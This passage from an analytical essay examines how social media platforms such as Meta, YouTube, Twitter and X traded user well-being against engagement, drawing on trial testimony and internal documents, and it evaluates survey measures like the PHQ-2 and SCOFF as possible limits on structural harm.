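Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, since people are far more likely to use a feature that is already on. MLex (2026) reports that the team came to think a default for all teenagers was unrealistic and narrowed its proposal to users who joined Instagram at 13. Leadership refused even that. ABC7's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) quotes Volichenko's testimony: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products.

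Leadership also declined to make Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, the default for younger teenagers. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that 8.7 per cent of users had adopted it, and that Volichenko expected the defaults to have a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

None of this shows how much the company would give up to prevent a given amount of harm. No figure for the expected loss has been published, and the loss seems to have been a forecast, because Volichenko spoke of fear that the metrics might fall. The reminder's benefit is just as uncertain. If most teenagers would have dismissed it and carried on scrolling, it would have prevented little harm, and the company's refusal would be weak evidence of what it was willing to give up to prevent harm.

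The testimony reveals more about the kind of rule Meta's managers applied. Restricting the default to 13-year-olds would have reduced both the loss to Meta and the benefit to users. A company willing to accept up to a fixed loss per unit of harm prevented would have had no more reason to approve the smaller proposal than the larger one, unless the youngest users had more to gain from each break. The team apparently hoped that a smaller total loss would be easier to approve, which makes more sense if managers had a cap on the total loss in mind.

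Volichenko also gave a reason managers might behave as if they had a cap. If the metrics dropped sharply, several levels of leadership would have to explain the loss to their superiors. They would not have to do the same if few teenagers used the safety tool. He said that when he raised the subject, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits. If the manager was right, Meta could get much of what it wanted from Take a Break by launching it, whether or not teenagers used it.

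#### Meta's reply

Mosseri denied that Instagram had stalled. "Most teens didn't want it," he testified, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports, but the company pushed ahead anyway. Notifications encouraging teenagers to turn the reminder on had helped less than he had hoped. In September 2024 Instagram switched it on by default in its new teen accounts, which in his view made the earlier low uptake "entirely moot". He also objected to the focus on a single feature when Instagram had launched many.

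Low uptake is weak evidence that teenagers disliked the reminder, since most feed controls go almost unused. It is also weak evidence for Bejar's claim that the company designed the feature to fail, because an optional setting built in good faith could go almost unused too. The choice to leave the reminder off by default was deliberate because the company understood the effect of defaults. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company knew fewer people would use Take a Break if it were off by default.

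Mosseri's point about 2024 shows that Meta eventually accepted a change it had refused. Meta may have come to care more about excessive use, or learned that the change would reduce engagement less than it had feared. But a lawyer for Colorado pointed out that the states had sued in 2023, before the default changed. Once a company is being sued, any safety feature also helps it legally, so it could accept the same change and the same loss of engagement without valuing teenagers' well-being any more than before.

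Volichenko left Meta because he felt the company did not share his values, which may have influenced his account. The internal documents and Fogu's testimony support what he says about the low uptake and the importance of the default, but his explanation of why leadership refused depends much more on his word.

### Whether the people deciding saw the evidence of harm

A decision shows how much weight a platform gives to a harm only if the people who made the decision knew roughly how large the harm was. The Oakland trial cast some doubt on whether they did. Fogu's team made the 2023 presentation from which staff removed safety data. He acknowledged that one slide no longer included a figure showing that teenagers saw 1.5 times more bullying, suicide, hate, nudity and violent content than adults did. When Meta's lawyer questioned him, he said the figure appeared on a different slide.

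Employees wrote in messages that the lawyers were limiting what Mosseri saw because of his "litigation exposure." Mosseri said he had not known of these messages, and thought it made sense that the presentation's creators would want its contents to be accurate. If Fogu was right about the other slide, Mosseri could still have seen this figure. The messages are more troubling as evidence of a practice, because such legal advice would keep decision-makers from considering a harm without anyone having to judge it unimportant.

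Mosseri also said that Instagram had moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and reduced access to it across the company. This followed the whistleblower Frances Haugen's leak of internal documents in 2021. Restricting access makes another leak less likely, but probably also makes it harder for the engineers who change the feed to learn what the researchers have found.

The states also claimed that Meta hid what it knew from the public. In her opening statement, a lawyer for California described a business model that ended with hiding the truth, according to OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Volichenko testified that Meta routinely marked sensitive internal messages as attorney-client privileged, including almost anything it would not want the public to see. Meta's lawyers told the judge that the company had done nothing wrong. Bloomberg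 Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) reports that a year earlier, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company suppressed their work on children's safety.

Meta's lawyer in Oakland, Paul Schmidt, replied that the states were taking data points and studies out of context (Michigan Public, 2026). At a separate trial in Nashville, another Meta lawyer said the company had been open about the risks to teenagers and looked for problems so that it could fix them (The News International, *Meta accused of disregarding teen harm research in landmark child safety trial*, 2026).

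Schmidt also argued that research showed no clear association between adolescents' social media use and their well-being. Scientists dispute this, but if Meta's leaders believed it, their decisions mean something different. In the invented example, an outsider who thinks that change A would cut bad experiences by 0.5 points infers from the managers' refusal that they would give up at most 0.20 per cent of sessions for each point. If the managers expected a cut of only 0.05 points, the same refusal implies only that they would give up less than 2 per cent per point. An outsider therefore cannot tell from decisions alone whether a company cares little about a harm or doubts that it exists. That requires seeing the estimates the managers had, which are the documents the two sides were fighting over.

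### How far a selected sample can go

Lawyers for the states chose the exhibits in Oakland to win a case, and whistleblowers tend to leak what alarmed them. Axios' *Meta spars with states in opening arguments of child safety trial* (2026) reports that Schmidt warned jurors about "loose language" in internal messages. A dramatic phrase in a chat is indeed poor evidence of a company's policy. A record of a refused change is better evidence, but an outsider who sees mostly refusals learns mostly upper bounds on what the company would give up to reduce harm. Even a hundred refusals could not distinguish a company that would give up a little from one that would give up nothing. Only sacrifices the company accepted raise the lower bound, and those rarely become exhibits against it.

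The record also omits proposals that never reached a decision. Volichenko's team gave up on a default for all teenagers before leadership had to rule on the narrower version. Bejar testified that Meta's engineers had very good ideas for keeping eating-disorder content away from young users, but that review had whittled them down to "a little pebble that didn't make a difference" (Fortune, 2026). Bejar had been criticising Meta for years by then, and its lawyer asked him on cross-examination whether he had "solved" any of the safety risks he had worked on. If a company approves only the weakened version of a proposal, its log shows one accepted safety change and no refusals. Reviewers can weaken a proposal for good or bad reasons, but either way there is no test result for the original version.

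Lubin and Gilbert wrote that the attention economy produces decisions that put growth above all other considerations. Taken literally, this means a platform would never give up any growth for another goal, so one accepted loss would disprove it. Facebook's quality signals, which the company kept through two years of poor metrics, are a likely example of such a loss, though its managers may have expected the signals to increase growth eventually. The calmer news feed of 2020 and the break reminder of 2024 are possible examples too, but Facebook adopted the first during a contested election and the second while facing a lawsuit by the states. The public record is therefore compatible with Facebook being willing to give up a little growth for other goals, and more under outside pressure, but it is too thin to estimate how much.

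## Explicit goals that platforms have set

If a company wrote down how much harm it would accept, nobody would have to infer it from product decisions. Several companies have announced goals of their own for the effects of their feeds, as distinct from the targets that courts and settlements impose. To work as a limit, such a goal needs seven things:

1. a named effect on people or society
2. a population in which to look for the effect
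3. a measure
4. a threshold
5. a date by which the product must meet the threshold
6. a person who answers for the result
7. a consequence if the product misses the threshold

The following hypothetical goal for 2027 would have all seven. In every quarter, the average depression score of American girls aged 13 to 15 must be no more than 0.2 points higher than in a holdout group that kept the old feed. The head of the feed is responsible for the result, and if the difference is larger, the company returns to the last version that passed.

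It is easy to set a goal without a date or a responsible person. A company that misses its threshold can then say it is still working towards it, because no date was set. If no one is responsible for the goal, no one has to explain a miss, whereas managers at Meta had to explain why engagement dropped.

| Goal | Effect | Population | Measure | Threshold | Date | Who answers | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
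| YouTube, from 2015: satisfied viewers | Satisfaction | All viewers | Survey ratings | None | None | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Facebook, 2018: meaningful social interactions | Well-being | All users | Weighted count of interactions | None | None | Product teams | Nothing stated |
| Twitter, 2018: healthy conversation | Quality of public debate | None | Left to researchers | None | None | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
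| YouTube, 2021: less borderline content | None, only exposure | None | Share of views | 0.5% | None | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| X, 2025: unregretted time | Regret | All users | None given | None | None | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI's Sora app, 2025: better lives | Quality of life | All users | Users' own judgement | A majority | After six months | Nobody named | Change or close the app |
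| BBC, under its charter | An informed public, among others | UK audiences | Mostly output | On output only | Yearly | BBC Board | Regulator can fine it |

None of these goals put a working limit on a measured societal effect. Sora's goal had most of the parts of such a limit, but OpenAI closed the app before it could apply. YouTube's 2021 target is numeric, but it limits what people see rather than the effects on them. These cases therefore don't contradict Lubin and Gilbert's claim that platforms lacked explicit goals, though companies may have internal goals they have never announced.

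### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, traced the reasoning to a post by two Facebook researchers a month earlier. The researchers cited studies suggesting that people feel worse after scrolling passively and better after interacting with people they care about.

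Facebook also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. People were also posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible. An employee said in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

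#### From well-being to points

Facebook told investors it would measure meaningful interactions by asking a panel of thousands of people what they had found most meaningful. Internally, teams measured the change's success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

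Facebook chose the first weights quickly. CNN Business quoted an internal note from December 2017 about how to use "rigorous research and science" to set them in just over a month. A company spokeswoman replied that significant research went into the change and that Facebook had tested various versions before launch.

The weights gave high scores to posts that started arguments. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed had a hit with "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, they alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

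Such a measure can rise while what it is meant to track falls. Suppose 90 of every 100 posts are friendly and draw two friendly comments each, while the other 10 are divisive and draw 20 hostile comments each. A feed that shows every post equally often averages 3.8 comments per post shown, 1.8 of them friendly. If the feed instead shows posts in proportion to their comments, divisive posts take up 53 per cent of it. Comments per post shown then triple to about 11.5, but friendly ones fall to about 0.9.

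Facebook relied on research that compared ways of using social media, and turned it into a goal of finding whatever got the most interaction. But people who comment more could still have been happier, on average, under the old feed. Publishers then made more of what the feed rewarded, an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people aim for it.

#### What Facebook's researchers found

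The change did fairly well on engagement. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Researchers later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. According to an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to shift its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Another report that year, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics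 such as abortion and guns, and that the angry emoji dominated many pages.

Some of these witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's chief executive, who complained to Facebook about the change, depended on Facebook for traffic, and a party that attacks its opponents may want an excuse for doing so. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The surveys and the findings on reshares are better evidence because they came from researchers with no obvious reason to make the change look bad, but they concern the quality of the feed. Nobody has published a measurement of how the change affected well-being, which it was supposed to improve.

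#### What Facebook altered

Staff traced part of the problem to a ranking term called "downstream MSI" (MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions"). It promoted a post if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In tests, weakening this term for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

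When the team proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to the team leader's notes, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI for the sake of users' well-being, but now used it as a guardrail metric that could block attempts to make the feed less harmful if they materially reduced interaction.

Facebook also eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, according to *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022). In August 2021 the company began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a scholarly review, treats Facebook's changes to its metrics as a sign that engineers have little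 control over the outcome. The later fixes suggest that engineers had more control than that, at least over false content, once they looked at the right outcome and had permission to act.

### Stray's two cases

Stray, writing before the internal documents became public, presented Facebook's change as one of two cases in which a large platform had said it was optimising for something like well-being. The other was YouTube, which had previously pursued an explicit goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Its engineers looked for changes that might add as little as 0.2 per cent to watch time, and in 2016 they found about 150 of them. If each had added exactly 0.2 per cent, together they would have raised viewing by about 35 per cent.

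Around 2015, YouTube began adding satisfaction to its objectives. According to YouTube's post on its recommendation system, it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict everyone else's, and keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

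Stray concluded from the two cases that large companies will sometimes accept less engagement for a social purpose. Facebook had told investors that changes to its video recommendations and other quality changes cut time spent by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz reported weaken this example, since Facebook was also trying to revive commenting and posting and may have accepted less time spent for that reason.

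When YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove, watch time in the affected group was down by half a per cent after three weeks. YouTube kept the change anyway, and after three months watch time had recovered and risen. The public record contains few other cases of a platform accepting a loss of known size. This one does not show how much watch time YouTube would give up for a given improvement, because there is no estimate of the benefit to viewers.

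Stray objected that neither company had published the results or reported consulting the people it meant to benefit. He also objected that adding up individual satisfaction can miss harm to a community. YouTube's own post gives the example of a viewer who may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

### YouTube's target for borderline content

YouTube permits borderline videos, such as conspiracy theories and false medical claims, but does not want to promote them. In a January 2019 post, it announced that it would recommend fewer of them, giving a phony miracle cure as an example. By 2021 it aimed to keep views of borderline content that come from recommendations below 0.5 per cent of all views on YouTube, as Singal (2021) reported that October in *YouTube aims to reduce borderline content views from recommendations to below 0.5%*.

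To measure this, YouTube needs to know which videos are borderline. Evaluators around the world judge a sample using public guidelines, considering, for instance, whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Doctors and other experts help with specialised subjects. YouTube trains a model to reproduce these judgements, applies it to every video, and demotes those it classifies as borderline. If YouTube uses the same model to count borderline views, a video the model misses is not demoted and its views are not counted.

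YouTube reported that, after the 2019 changes, watch time in the United States fell by 70 per cent for borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe to. The reductions reached every market by March 2021, according to a YouTube leaflet. In the leaflet, YouTube words the target differently, as views of "non-subscribed, recommended borderline content" below 0.5 per cent, and doesn't say what total the percentage is based on.

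YouTube described the level in 2021 as "significantly below 1%", which could be above or below the target. Tubefilter (2022) reported that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, used the same phrase the following February. Tubefilter described the figure as the share of borderline views that came from recommendations, which is a different quantity. YouTube probably meant a share of all views, because it had said only that borderline videos got most of their views elsewhere, which would be a weak way to describe more than 99%. It is unclear whether YouTube still tracks the target.

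A share of views is a poor guide to harm even when its definition is clear. Suppose YouTube has a million views in one year, and 6,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent, are recommended views of borderline videos. The next year, more music views bring the total to two million, while recommended borderline views rise to 9,000. The share falls to 0.45 per cent and YouTube meets its target, although recommended borderline views have risen by 50 per cent. Like prevalence, the share doesn't show how many people watched, or whether anyone believed a video and refused medical treatment because of it. It also cannot cover structural harm, because it applies to single videos.

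Meeting the target may not have cost YouTube much. The company says that most viewers do not want borderline videos recommended to them and that many advertisers avoid such videos, so each view is a lost chance to earn money. A limit that fits the company's commercial interest can still do good, but it reveals little about what the company would do if a limit reduced its growth.

### Twitter's search for a measure of healthy conversation

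In March 2018, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, promised a "rigorous and independently vetted set of metrics" for the health of public conversation, as quoted in TNW's *Twitter's newly commissioned health studies may be shots in the dark* (2018). In its call for proposals, Twitter promised to hold itself publicly accountable for progress. It pointed to four indicators from Cortico, a non-profit research organisation: shared attention, shared reality, variety of opinion and receptivity.

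More than 230 teams applied, and in July Twitter chose two. One, led from Oxford, would study whether contact between different groups on Twitter reduced prejudice. The other, led by the political scientist Rebekah Tromble, would measure echo chambers and hostile speech. Bocconi University's *Devising Metrics for Assessing Echo Chambers, Incivility, and Intolerance on Twitter* lists the four metrics her team planned: mutual recognition, diversity of perspectives, incivility and intolerance. Incivility and intolerance are separate metrics because rudeness can help people get heard in politics, whereas intolerant speech attacks people for characteristics such as race.

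Twitter did not say what it would do with the results, an objection TNW's article raised on the day of the announcement. A year later, Tromble told Wood (2019), in *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem*, that outside academics were not privy to the company's thinking about how it might apply the metrics.

#### What the researchers delivered

*Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"* (Hada, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presents two metrics of viewpoint diversity. *Representation* compares the mix of views in one conversation with the mix across all conversations on the topic. *Fragmentation* measures the variety of views an individual user encounters. The researchers tried both on English-language tweets about immigration and, as a less political comparison, daylight saving time.

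They also looked at who replied to whom. The table shows what share of the replies that took a side were against immigration or against daylight saving, depending on the issue.

| Topic | Replies to tweets against it | Replies to tweets in favour of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 77% were against | 51% were against | 26 points |
| Daylight saving time | 62% were against | 38% were against | 24 points |

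Hada and colleagues took the first row as evidence that anti-immigrant views circulate largely in echo chambers, while pro-immigrant views meet regular opposition. But the gap, which reflects how much more often people reply to their own side, is almost the same for both topics. The main difference is that tweets about immigration get more negative replies, whichever side the original tweet took. A company that set a goal for echo chambers based on the 77 per cent figure might mistake a widespread opinion for a fault in its feed.

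Representation would be hard to use as a goal for a similar reason. A conversation scores zero, the lowest divergence, if its mix of views matches that of the topic as a whole. If the topic is lopsided, a conversation that scores zero is lopsided too, so somebody would have to decide what mix is healthy before choosing a threshold.

The researchers also could not isolate the recommender's contribution. Twitter funded them without controlling the findings, but its call for proposals offered only public data. Public tweets show who replied to whom, but not which tweets the recommender showed to people who didn't reply. Rate limits on Twitter's data service remained a major obstacle to collecting even the public tweets, and 63 per cent of the immigration conversations were in disconnected pieces, partly because of deleted tweets and private accounts.

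#### How the effort ended

There is no public sign that Twitter used either metric in a product decision. Its internal health team did influence some launches, but Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart* describes how easily managers could leave it out. In 2021 the company rushed out Spaces, a live audio feature, without a full assessment of the main risks, and white nationalists and terrorists used it. An internal review months later concluded that Twitter had not prioritized those risks before launch.

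Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022. During the turmoil that followed, many health researchers quit, and their team shrank from 15 full-time staff to two. By the time Tromble and her co-authors published their metrics in December, Musk owned the company and Dorsey had left as chief executive a year earlier.

Twitter kept the word "healthy" but gave it a definition that was easier to meet. In July 2023, responding to a report of rising harmful content, the company said that 99.99 per cent of tweet impressions were healthy, according to Fortune (2023). By this the company meant that only a small amount of content required enforcement, so the figure resembles the inverse of Meta's prevalence metric. *How User Experience Metrics Complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"* contrasts it with what users considered bad on the platform, such as misogyny and constant arguing. Most of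 that content would count as healthy under Twitter's definition, and the article argues that companies should not remove most of it.

### A broadcaster with goals from outside

Public-service media, by contrast, do not choose their own purposes. The BBC's Royal Charter gives it five, the first of which is to provide impartial news and information that helps people understand and engage with the world. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also sets conditions in the BBC's operating licence, such as minimum hours of news on the main television channels, and can fine the BBC for breaching them. Recommenders in the BBC's apps have to serve the Charter's purposes as well as keep their audience.

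This arrangement specifies who sets the goal and who is accountable for it, which the commercial platforms mostly didn't do, but it leaves open what to measure. The BBC can count exactly how many hours of news it broadcasts, but that count doesn't measure how much people watch, and those who watch may be no better informed.

Stray worked through the same difficulty for an imagined national news recommender that tries to expose people to diverse views. An engineer could estimate each article's political position and score a list by the average distance between its articles. Articles at −1, 0 and 1 are 1, 1 and 2 apart, so that list scores about 1.33, while three articles at the same position score zero. This score measures only the list, but the purpose of diversity is to make readers more tolerant or better informed. Stray cited research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation,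 and Tromble told Wood that her team had seen people become more entrenched in this way. A recommender could therefore exceed a diversity quota while making polarisation worse, so Stray recommended measuring polarisation and tolerance directly.

### Goals announced and dropped in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Musk said that X's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", because negative posts increased the total time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent. Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app* reproduces the post, which did not explain how to distinguish regretted time from unregretted time. Even with a good measure, the goal would not limit regretted time, since a change that added one unregretted minute and ten regretted minutes to a user's day would still count as progress.

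OpenAI made a more definite promise that autumn for Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. Otherwise, he said, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would discontinue the service. OpenAI said the ranking itself used signals such as views, likes, comments and requests to see less of something, so the promise was separate from the ranking formula, as a limit on structural harm has to be.

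The threshold was loose, because it could be met if 51 per cent of users felt better off, no matter how much worse off the other 49 per cent were. Teenagers could make up a large share of that 49 per cent. People also find it hard to judge what their lives would have been like without an app. A survey of current users would leave out anyone who had quit because Sora was bad for them, so its results would look too favourable.

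OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, a few days before the app's first users could have looked back on six months of use. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a narrower company focus and a shortage of computing power. In an interview reported by Çelebi (2026), Altman said he had wanted to avoid the addictive features that would have made the app commercially viable. Avoiding them would be a sacrifice for users' sake if Sora could otherwise have succeeded, but the shortage of computing power gave OpenAI a reason to close the app however its users felt.

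## Choosing the harm, the population and the measure

Facebook wanted to improve its users' well-being but ended up measuring how many comments they wrote. A company can easily make this mistake if it starts from a number it already has. Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024) advise people who build search engines and recommender systems to define an effect before measuring it (*Not Just Algorithms*). Setting a limit on structural harm therefore means naming the harm and the population that might suffer it before choosing a questionnaire.

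### Three tests for a measure

Lubin and Gilbert want every measure to be actionable, critical and comparable.

An actionable measure gives results while the company can still change its decision. A depression score collected each quarter from users of a new feed and from a holdout group is actionable, because the company can withdraw the feed if its users score worse than the holdout group. The national suicide rate measures a graver outcome, but it isn't actionable because nobody could trace a rise in it to one quarter's changes to one app.

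A critical measure concerns the health of a defined group or how well a basic institution works. Limits restrict what designers may do, so Lubin and Gilbert think only a compelling public interest can justify them. Depression among girls aged 13 to 15 meets this standard, but annoyance at the number of ads does not, although Instagram asked about it in its survey of bad experiences.

A comparable measure is simple and standard enough to mean the same thing for different products. The general trust question, which asks whether most people can be trusted, is comparable because YouTube and Snapchat could use identical words. TikTok's "survey inappropriate rate" is not comparable because a company with different content guidelines could get a different rate for the same videos. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by TikTok staff, describes how TikTok asks viewers whether a video is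 suitable for its platform and offers reasons that match its own guidelines.

### Five candidates

Lubin and Gilbert would leave the final choice to a panel of experts, but they suggest the first four measures in the table. The fifth is a common way to measure hostility between political camps.

| Measure | Scoring | Original use | Can it register a small change across a population? |
|---|---|---|---|
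| PHQ-2 (depression) | 0 to 6; 3 or more suggests depression | Screening patients | Probably, through the average score |
| GAD-2 (anxiety) | 0 to 6; 3 or more suggests an anxiety disorder | Screening patients | Probably, through the average score |
| SCOFF (eating disorders) | 0 to 5; 2 or more raises suspicion | Screening patients | No evidence that it can |
| General trust question | Share who say most people can be trusted | National surveys | Poorly |
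| Feeling thermometer (political hostility) | 0 to 100 for each party | Political surveys | Probably |

#### Depression and anxiety

The PHQ-2 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has been bothered by "little interest or pleasure in doing things" and by "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless". The answers are "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) and "nearly every day" (3). Someone who felt down on several days and had little interest or pleasure in things on more than half the days scores 3, the usual cut-off. The GAD-2 uses the same answers and cut-off but asks about feeling nervous, anxious or on edge and about being unable to stop or control worrying.

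Doctors use the cut-off to decide whom to examine further. It is less useful for tracking a population. *Structural Racism and Adolescent Mental Health Disparities in Northern California* cites a validation study in which the PHQ-2 cut-off caught 74 per cent of adolescents with major depression and correctly cleared 75 per cent of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 teenagers are depressed, 74 of them screen positive, but so do 225 of the other 900. If ten more teenagers become depressed, the number of positives rises from 299 to about 304. The screen therefore shows only half of the real increase, because

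change in share screening positive = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in true share

and 0.74 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.49. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test catches, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

The average score uses more of the information, since it rises whenever anyone's score rises, even from 0 to 1. *Relationship between interprofessional collaboration and psychological distress experienced by healthcare professionals* reports a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for a German reference sample. If one user in ten scored one point higher on one question, the average would rise by 0.1 points, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

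Some evidence suggests that the two questionnaires track changes over time. Hlynsson and Carlbring (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of the PHQ-2 and GAD-2*, studied Swedish adults who had sought online therapy and concluded that both work for monitoring symptoms during treatment. But they judged each short questionnaire against a longer one that contains the same two questions, which guarantees some agreement. Therapy should also change scores much more than a new feed would, and nobody in the study was under 18.

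Age also affects the accuracy of short screening questionnaires. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compared the two-question PHQ-2 with the full nine-question version and found that the PHQ-2 correctly cleared 90 per cent of Generation Z respondents and 96 to 97 per cent of older ones. A higher rate of positives among the young is therefore partly an artefact of the test. A limit should be based on comparing teenagers with similar teenagers on a reference feed, because the same errors affect both groups.

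#### Eating disorders

The SCOFF takes its name from five yes-or-no questions. They ask whether people make themselves **s**ick when uncomfortably full, worry about losing **c**ontrol over how much they eat, have lost more than **o**ne stone in three months, believe they are **f**at when others say they are too thin, and would say that **f**ood dominates their lives.

Lähteenmäki, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2009), in *Validation of the Finnish version of the SCOFF questionnaire among young adults*, compared 541 people's questionnaire answers with clinical interviews. Nine people had a current eating disorder. The SCOFF flagged seven of them but also 65 people without one, so fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged had the illness. It was much better at ruling the illness out, as none of the nine had answered "no" to every question.

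The questionnaire's developers have objected to wider uses. Coop, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *The use and misuse of the SCOFF screening measure over two decades*, reviewed 180 papers and judged that 117 had used it inappropriately. One common error was to treat the score as a scale of symptoms. They also criticised England's national health survey for using it to estimate how many people have eating disorders. A quarterly limit on the average SCOFF score would repeat the first error, and a limit on the share of users who screen positive would come close to the second. The question about weight loss is also a problem, because an answer given six weeks into a test also covers the six weeks before it. A platform worried about eating disorders would need a questionnaire validated as a scale, or clinical interviews with a sample of users.

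#### Trust

Respondents to the general trust question choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful when dealing with people". The Pew Research Center also asks whether most people would try to take advantage or try to be fair, and whether they mostly help others or look out for themselves. One point for each trusting answer would give a scale from 0 to 3.

Lubin and Gilbert favour these questions partly because the results have been stable over many years. This suits a researcher who follows a country across decades, but if trust hardly changes in a year, changes made to a feed over one quarter may not have a measurable effect on it. The questions also allow only two answers, so a person can become much warier without changing their answer.

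#### Political hostility

A feeling thermometer asks people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Political scientists often subtract a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. A voter who gives 75 to her own party and 25 to the other has a gap of 50. If her own party then disappoints her and she lowers its rating to 60, the gap falls to 35 even though she is just as hostile to the other party. A limit on hostility should therefore use the rating of the other party alone.

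The long scale can register a slight cooling toward a party that a yes-or-no question would miss. A scandal may also move the ratings, but in an A/B test it should affect both groups about equally. A given drop is harder to interpret, because no rating marks the point at which dislike of a party becomes a harm, whereas a PHQ-2 score of 3 has a rough clinical interpretation.

### What an average hides

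Suppose a new feed worsens the mood of 5 per cent of users by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves everyone else unchanged. The change in the average is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share of users:

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.02 standard deviations

With the German standard deviation, the affected users' PHQ-2 scores worsen by about half a point, but the average across all users worsens by less than 0.03 points. On a platform with 100 million users, five million people would have got worse. If the feed also improved everyone else's mood by 0.03 standard deviations, the average would improve slightly.

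In *Estimated Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Clinically Significant Anxiety and Depression*, Kessler, Ruhm and colleagues (2022) used telephone surveys of 1.4 million American adults to compare 2017–2019 with the first ten months of the pandemic. The estimated rate of clinically significant anxiety and depression rose by 0.4 percentage points overall, but it rose by 2.4 points among students and fell by 4.2 points among people unable to work.

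The remedy is to measure vulnerable groups separately, which requires knowing who they are. Research that Lubin and Gilbert cite found the largest effects of social media among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. A single limit for "teenagers" would combine these ages with less sensitive ones.

Age and sex may still be the wrong categories. If the 5 per cent in the example are spread evenly across ages and sexes, each demographic group shows the same change of 0.02. Those people might share something else, such as a high depression score before the test began, so a platform should also group people by their earlier answers or behaviour.

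Those groups have to be defined before the test. If a company counts "heavy users" afterwards, the new feed may have changed who belongs to the group. Kessler and colleagues' figures contain a likely example of this problem. Among people who had been out of work for less than a year, the rate of anxiety and depression fell from 21.0 to 19.2 per cent in 2020. The group had doubled in size, and many of the newcomers had presumably been healthy workers until they lost their jobs in the pandemic, so the fall probably doesn't mean that unemployment had become less harmful to mental health.

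Some groups are too small to measure well, so Lubin and Gilbert recommend surveying extra members of those groups. They also suggest multilevel regression with poststratification, a method that estimates a small group's result partly from the results of similar people. This makes the estimates steadier, but it pulls an unusual group's estimate towards those of other groups. If a feed harms only that group, the method will tend to understate the harm.

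### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Lubin and Gilbert would begin with mental health, especially that of teenagers. They wrote in 2023 that research had "already convincingly demonstrated" systemic effects of social media on mental health and trust, citing a running literature review by Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge. Haidt, however, is a leading advocate of one side of the dispute. The evidence has improved since then but still doesn't settle whether social media harms teenagers' mental health.

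The best support comes from experiments in which people reduced their social media use. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants. Limiting or giving up social media reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 standard deviations (plausible range 0.10 to 0.41), after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. On the PHQ-2 this would be about a third of a point, equivalent to one person in three moving down one step on one question.

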